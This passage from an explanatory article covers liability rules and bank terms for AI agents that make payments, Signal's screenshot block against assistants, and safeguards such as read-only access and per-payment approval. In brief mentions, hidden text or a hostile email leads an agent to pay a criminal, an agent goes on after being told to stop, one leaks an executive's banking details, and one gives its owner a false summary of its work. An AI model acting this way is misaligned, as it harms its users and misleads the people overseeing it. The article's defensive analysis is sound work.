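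Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has much the same result. According to the official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder who lets someone use the card must pay even if that person exceeds the agreed limit. The commentary's examples are a family member and a coworker. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal analysis, applies the same reasoning to AI and calls the question of whether the user or the bank must pay "largely settled". But The Paypers reports that officials think the law may need clarification.

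| What happens | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds the user's limit | The user pays | The user pays, but may be able to dispute the purchase |
| The agent pays again after the user has told the bank or card issuer to stop accepting its payments | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A thief steals the login or card number from the agent's maker and uses it | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
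| Hidden text makes the agent pay a criminal | Unclear | Unclear, but the user has a better argument |

A credit card user owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if a thief orders online with only the card number. For unauthorised use of a bank account, the user can owe up to $50, up to $500 or an unlimited amount, depending on how quickly they report the loss. Under the CFPB commentary, the user's carelessness does not increase this amount.

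The hidden-text case is difficult because the criminal never has the password. The agent makes the payment with a login that the user gave it, so the bank could argue that the exclusion applies. The user could reply that the payment was really the criminal's. Regulation Z's commentary helps the user somewhat, because it treats a transaction as unauthorised if a person "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud". None of the examples in the CFPB's 2021 answers about bank transfers involves a misled AI agent.

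Wood also said that the user's only remedy is to cut the agent off, but users have the right to dispute a credit card purchase that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. According to Mondaq's article, the merchant would probably bear the loss if such a dispute succeeded. A dispute over the $900 flight would be hard to win, because the airline sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

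The user might also have a claim against the agent's maker. The article regards that question as open and thinks the answer will depend on what the user said and what records exist. Meta's terms make the user responsible for what Muse does, but the company also offers free purchase cover. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* describes this as up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other issues, which may or may not include a purchase the user never wanted. Among card companies, only American Express currently protects customers against an agent's wrong purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

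### Terms that go further than the law

In November, Citi changed its terms to make customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Citi's terms do not place this extra liability on customers who use the bank's own AI tools.

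The new terms appear to conflict with the CFPB's reading of the law when applied to hacking. In one of the regulator's examples of an unauthorised transfer, a hacker steals a customer's login from a company the customer had shared it with. The CFPB also states that no agreement can waive customers' rights under the law. A customer who believed Citi's terms might therefore give up a valid claim.

Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November, require customers to keep proof that they withdrew an agent's permission. Under Regulation E, a federal rule, the customer only has to notify the bank, and the bank can't delay its investigation while it waits for documents. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on. Under Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the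 customer also told the bank. Someone in Yue's position, whose agent doesn't stop when told to, should contact the bank immediately instead of repeating the instruction.

### Signal's incomplete block

Signal announced on 20 November that it would restrict screenshots on phones by default. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, was mainly concerned about assistants built into operating systems, such as Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini Intelligence, and called them "an existential threat to Signal". An assistant that captures the screen can send the text to a server outside Signal's control.

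TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* reports that the block is on by default on iPhones with iOS 27, and that users can pause it for ten minutes. Android varies too much between manufacturers for Signal to detect every screenshot, so the app turns on its protection when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. On a Mac, Signal cannot reliably block screenshots.

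Whittaker called the protections "incomplete", according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). They would not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests, because they cover neither notifications nor Macs. Signal's screenshot block also does nothing on the other person's phone if that person has switched it off, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*.

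Blocking screenshots can also make an app harder to use. In 2025, Signal stopped Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots, from capturing Signal's window by marking the window as copyrighted material. Help Net Security's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from screenshotting conversations* (2025) reports Signal's warning that this might interfere with screen readers used by visually impaired people. An operating system could avoid this problem by letting apps block AI but not accessibility software. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for better controls.

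Signal had no count of private chats that agents had read. It based its case on what the operating systems allow and on the Reuters tests. That evidence is enough to justify a setting that users can turn off, especially because the other people in a chat never agreed to let an agent read it.

### People who use agents anyway

Realtid quotes Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali as saying that most people don't even know what agents are. Chris Franco, the marketing entrepreneur who used his agents to find unused subscriptions, says advertisers have collected his data for 20 years and given him only better-targeted adverts in return. He considers an agent "a much better deal", but he gives his agents strict instructions and watches what they do. He compared giving an agent a credit card without limits to giving the card to a teenager.

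Matt Fredrikson, who monitors his own agents with his company's tools, suggests that ordinary users ask an agent for a plain-language summary of how it did a task. The summary may reveal a misunderstanding, but it can also be false, like the Grok Bot's answer to its owner at NewCore.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was internally testing ClawPilot, a desktop product based on OpenClaw. A company can reasonably experiment with software that it would not let employees install on their own, and Microsoft presumably thinks it can make such an agent safe enough to be useful. The test does not show that Microsoft has succeeded, or that Nadella was wrong about the version people were using in February.

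When companies refuse outside agents, customers must also rely on the agents those companies supply. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News that it may be hard to know whether an agent is working for the shopper or the retailer. She noted that people who used Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, had baskets almost 40% larger than other shoppers'. Walmart has an obvious reason to want larger baskets, though people may use Sparky when they already have a lot to buy. A bank's agent might similarly be less likely to recommend a rival's savings account.

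### What each restriction prevents

Banks and users can choose among several restrictions, which protect against different failures.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside agents | Access by any agent the bank recognises | Agents that pass for the customer | Users lose harmless help too |
| Read-only access | Payments and transfers through that connection | The agent leaks or misreports what it reads | The user must make every payment |
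| Approval of each payment | Payments the user would refuse if correctly informed | The user approves by reflex or trusts a false summary | Interruptions |

A ban is the simplest restriction to explain, and it suits a state agency or a bank's own computers, where one mistake can affect many people. It is less suitable for a customer's own account, because a customer determined to use an agent may share a password anyway, and the bank then has less control than it would over an approved connection.

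Someone like Franco, who wants an agent to find wasteful spending, would keep most of the benefit with read-only access. That restriction would have prevented an unwanted transfer, but not the October leak, in which Grok Bot put an executive's banking details in a company Slack channel.

Approving each payment takes little time, because an agent makes far fewer payments than searches. If it makes 20 a month and the user spends 15 seconds checking each one, that adds up to an hour a year. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. The approval screen should take the payee and amount directly from the payment system, not from the agent's description, because a hostile email may have misled the agent. Even then, the user might approve a false invoice that looks genuine.

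Theo Wasserberg of the financial technology company Embat proposes giving agents the kind of mandate that businesses already give employees to act on their accounts, with set limits, a second person's approval for some payments and a record of who authorised what. An agent with such a mandate could pay a $60 electricity bill without asking but would need approval to send $2,000 to a new payee. Visa's new rules move in this direction. According to Mondaq's article, they require providers of agent payments to verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records.

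Users can limit their losses without waiting for their banks. Kiplinger's article passes on the advice to give an agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. If the account holds $300 and has no overdraft, the agent can't lose more than $300 from it, whether it misunderstands an instruction or follows one from a criminal. This works only if the agent can't get into the user's main account, including with login codes sent to an inbox it can read.
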